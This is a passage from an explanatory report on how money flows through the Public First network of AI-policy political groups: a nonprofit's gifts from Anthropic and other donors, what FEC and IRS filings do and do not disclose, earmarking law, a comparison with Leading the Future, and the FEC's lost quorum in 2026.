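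Gifts to the nonprofit don't appear in FEC filings. Public Citizen, a watchdog group, wrote that Anthropic's first $20 million "does not yet appear in FEC disclosures". It probably never will, because Anthropic gave the money to a nonprofit and barred its use in elections.

The nonprofit's tax return will show more about where its money went than where it came from. It must list grants to other groups and payments to political committees, and it may show the size of large gifts, but the IRS stopped requiring 501(c)(4)s to report donors' names in 2020. If Public First Action uses the calendar year, its return for 2026 is due in May 2027, and an extension could delay it until November, a year after the midterms. The Wisconsin Examiner covered a complaint that accused another nonprofit, the Jobs First Coalition, of leaving direct and indirect campaign activity off its returns and said the omission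 could bring up to three years in prison.

Even when a super PAC must legally name its donors, voters may not learn who they are until after a vote. Jobs and Democracy PAC's last report before the New York primary on 23 June stopped at 3 June. It covered $1.3 million from Public First, but voters could not yet see that Dario Amodei had given Public First $1 million in May. Public First filed its own report late on 15 July, three weeks after the primary. The $2 million it sent to Jobs and Democracy PAC on 12 June also came too late for any report before the vote.

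### Tracing $1.5 million

Public First began 2026 with no money. By 31 March it had received $1 million from Public First Action, $500,000 from Michael Cohen, who researches AI policy at the University of California, Berkeley, and $300 in small gifts. It gave $740,000 of this to Jobs and Democracy PAC and $300,000 to Defending Our Values PAC, Axios reported. After running costs of about $14,500, it had about $446,000 left.

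A voter who sees an ad from Jobs and Democracy PAC could trace this money as follows:

1. The ad names Jobs and Democracy PAC as its sponsor.
2. That committee's report lists $740,000 from Public First.
3. Public First's report lists Cohen, with an employer and occupation, and Public First Action.
4. Public First Action publishes no list of donors, so the trail ends there.

Public First passed on $1.04 million but received only $500,000 from Cohen, so at least $540,000 must have come from the nonprofit. Public First paid the Republican committee, Defending Our Values PAC, $300,000 on 11 February, before the nonprofit's $1 million arrived on 24 February, according to Citation Needed. That $300,000 was therefore Cohen's money. At most $200,000 of Cohen's gift was left for the Democratic committee, so at least 73% of that committee's $740,000 came from the nonprofit.

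The nonprofit also gave the two partisan committees $4.5 million directly that month. For that money, the trail ends one step sooner.

### When the named donor isn't the real one

Federal law bans making a contribution in someone else's name and knowingly accepting such a contribution. It also bans federal contractors from contributing to parties, committees or candidates in federal elections. Whether someone has violated either ban depends on who really made the contribution.

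If a donor supports Public First Action's general work and the nonprofit's managers later decide to fund a super PAC, the nonprofit is the contributor. If the donor tells the nonprofit to pass the money on (earmarking), the donor is the true contributor. The super PAC's report would then list the wrong source, and a donor with a federal contract would also have broken the ban on contributions from federal contractors.

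It is less clear what counts as proof. In *Complaint for Injunctive and Declaratory Relief*, two Georgia voters, Lewicki and Shklovsky (2024), rely on the FEC's earmarking rules, under which any "designation, instruction, or encumbrance" can be enough. But the FEC's *First General Counsel's Report* on their case notes that those rules don't apply to gifts to super PACs. The agency's staff looked instead at the structure of the whole transaction, which could catch a donor who never put an instruction in writing.

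### The Georgia case, MUR 8110

The two voters had complained to the FEC about $5 million that an unknown donor or donors gave to a new nonprofit in 2020. That nonprofit sent $4.9 million to two other new nonprofits, one called Policies, Solutions, and Action for America (PSAA). Those two nonprofits then gave $2.795 million to three super PACs active in Georgia's Senate elections.

FEC staff checked for six signs that a group is only passing on someone else's money, and the table applies them to Public First Action.

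| Sign | PSAA | Public First Action |
|---|---|---|
| Gives soon after it forms | Ten weeks | About a month, with a first known gift of $50,000 |
| Gives soon after it receives money | Three days at most | Five days after Anthropic announced its gift; unknown for other donors |
| Little earlier activity | None found | A public launch and policy agenda, then ads and a candidate questionnaire |
| Large gifts compared with other spending | Nearly all its spending | $24.3 million of about $44 million in known payments and plans |
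| Passes on most of what it receives | 96% | About 30% or less |
| No online presence | None found | Has a website |

Public First Action resembles PSAA in being new and perhaps in how quickly it paid the super PACs. Otherwise it looks much more like a working organization than a shell. But a working organization can still pass on one donor's money, so this doesn't clear every gift it received. In earlier cases the FEC pursued people and groups that had passed on only half or a third of a payment, a day or two after receiving it.

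In the Georgia case, the first nonprofit's president swore that no donor had directed how it should use the money, and said the group had promised the donor to decide this "in its sole discretion". Despite these written assurances, the FEC staff recommended finding reason to believe that the unknown donor had broken the law.

The commissioners split three to three along party lines and closed the case in July 2024. According to Lewicki and Shklovsky, the three who saw no reason to investigate objected that the complaint did not give the dates of about $3.3 million in transfers. Those dates weren't public, so the complainants could hardly have supplied them. The complainants still didn't know who had given the $5 million when they sued the FEC that August.

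### Could Anthropic fund elections as a contractor?

Soon after the network's launch, the Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* argued that Anthropic could get around the contractor ban by giving anonymously to the nonprofit, which could then fund the super PACs. The Defense Department had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

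Craig Holman of Public Citizen told the newspaper that earmarking the money for a super PAC would still be illegal, but that the FEC tended to "look the other way." He had filed many complaints about contractors giving indirectly, and none had led to enforcement. Even direct violations draw small fines, such as the $56,000 the FEC fined the Hamilton Company over a $300,000 gift to a super PAC. Carson replied that the network was attracting a diverse coalition of donors, but neither he nor a spokesperson would promise to refuse Anthropic's money.

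Anthropic's gift terms answer most of this argument because they bar the use of its money in elections, which is the opposite of earmarking it for a super PAC. If Public First Action has kept to those terms, Anthropic has not funded the super PACs through the nonprofit. The gifts also weren't anonymous. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) overlooks the distinction between these restricted gifts and election funding when it includes Anthropic among donors making "an open effort to elect candidates".

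Anthropic did not disclose the restriction until April 2026, two months after the first gift, when Transformer asked whether the donation complied with the contractor ban. By then several news outlets had reported that the money would fund election ads, and neither Anthropic nor the nonprofit had corrected them. Transformer argued that the mistake helped the nonprofit by making it look like a match for Leading the Future, which may have attracted donors and reassured politicians.

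### Who gave the $5.5 million?

By April, Public First Action had passed $5.5 million to the super PACs. Given the restriction, Transformer concluded that if none of this money was Anthropic's, it must have come from other donors, whose identities were not public.

This holds up well if the nonprofit kept to Anthropic's terms, because it had other money. Transformer reported that Carson told The New York Times in about February that his group had raised nearly $50 million. A spokesperson later did not say whether he meant the nonprofit or the super PACs. If he meant the nonprofit, other donors had already given it nearly $30 million, several times what it sent to the super PACs that month. The same reasoning applies to the $24.3 million that the nonprofit had given the super PACs by the end of September.

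Transformer overstated its evidence when it wrote that these donors had "declined to expose their identity". Some may have given to the nonprofit without thinking about disclosure, and the super PACs may already name some of them as donors of separate gifts. The payments also don't show that donors meant their money for elections, since the nonprofit's managers may have decided later to spend it that way.

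Anthropic's money could still have helped indirectly by freeing other donors' money for elections. If the nonprofit had already planned to spend $20 million on education, Anthropic's gift would have freed up to $20 million from other donors. That wouldn't make Anthropic the source of the $5.5 million, so Transformer's conclusion still holds. How much the gift added to the network's election spending depends on how much the nonprofit would have spent on education without it.

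The gifts also increase the amount that the nonprofit can spend on elections under tax law. People usually interpret the limit as half of its total spending, so each dollar of Anthropic's money that it spends on education lets it spend almost another dollar from other donors on elections.

Public First Action's known election payments come to about $29.3 million, including the money for the Rutinel and Wiener efforts. To keep these below half of its spending, it would need to spend more than $29.3 million on other work. Its $15 million campaign for Republican lawmakers covers about half of that, if it counts as policy work. If the IRS treated the campaign as election work, the nonprofit would need more than $44.3 million of other spending, which is more than Anthropic's two gifts combined. These sums are only a rough guide, because the actual test applies to a group's activities as a whole,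 in each tax year separately.

The FEC has a similar test. A group whose major purpose is electing candidates must register as a political committee and name its donors. There is no exact threshold, but Lewicki and Shklovsky argue that spending half of a year's budget on elections is enough. Anthropic's gifts fund education work, which makes the nonprofit less likely to meet this test, so they may help keep other donors' names private.

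Public First Action told Transformer that it does not comment on its donors as a matter of policy. Transformer considered this inconsistent with the group's top policy issue, "Accountability and Transparency". Transformer acknowledged, however, that transparency about AI models is meant to help the public judge whether they are dangerous, while campaign finance disclosure is meant to prevent corruption. Still, a group that asks companies to disclose more than the law requires could reasonably do the same about its own election money. It could name the donors behind its super PAC payments, with their consent, and keep the rest private.

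Cohen, whose own gift is public, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". It is common, but the network depends on it far more than the main party groups do. According to the political reform group Issue One, the four leading super PACs for House and Senate races raised 24% of their money from allied nonprofits between January 2025 and March 2026. The Public First network's share was about 82% by the end of September 2026.

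### What Leading the Future discloses

Leading the Future discloses more than the Public First network about who pays for its election ads. Axios reported that it raised $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, all from Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Readers of its filings can therefore connect the ads to people with a financial interest in AI rules, but they can't trace most of the Public First network's money this way.

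Leading the Future's disclosure has gaps too. According to Transformer, its nonprofit, Build American AI, almost certainly has other donors that it doesn't name. But that money pays for a policy group, and Leading the Future does most of its election work through its super PACs. Leading the Future also accepted $100,000 through Perplex AI, a legally separate entity linked to Perplexity, an AI company that the contractor ban covers.

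Its two partisan super PACs, American Mission and Think Big, also face a complaint about how they report their spending. In May 2026, Campaign Legal Center accused them of hiding which firms they pay to make their ads, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). Each had sent more than 90% of its spending to two Delaware corporations, a total of over $10 million. Both corporations were registered on the same day and gave mail centers as their addresses. By contrast, Jobs and Democracy PAC names its main ad firm in its filings.

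Hidden donors are usually a more serious problem for voters than hidden vendors, because donors may want something from the candidate who wins. Hidden vendors make it harder to check whether a super PAC is coordinating with a campaign, for example through shared consultants.

### Complaints and the missing quorum

No FEC complaint against the Public First network had become public by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that none was filed, because the FEC keeps complaints confidential until it closes the case, though filers may publicize their own.

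The FEC could not have acted on a complaint during the campaign, because opening an investigation takes four votes and the six-member commission had only two members. *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the commission had lacked a quorum for 19 months, the longest gap in its history. More than 300 enforcement cases were waiting, and about a third were close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. Staff continued to publish reports and question errors, as they did with Jobs and Democracy PAC's late notices in July.

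The Senate was due to vote on two Republican nominees on the evening of 7 December 2026. Confirming them would give the commission four members, two from each party, and restore its quorum. Issue One's *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months* called on the restored commission to clear the backlog and investigate serious complaints. But with only four members, all of them would have to agree to open an investigation, so a single commissioner could block a case like the one from Georgia.
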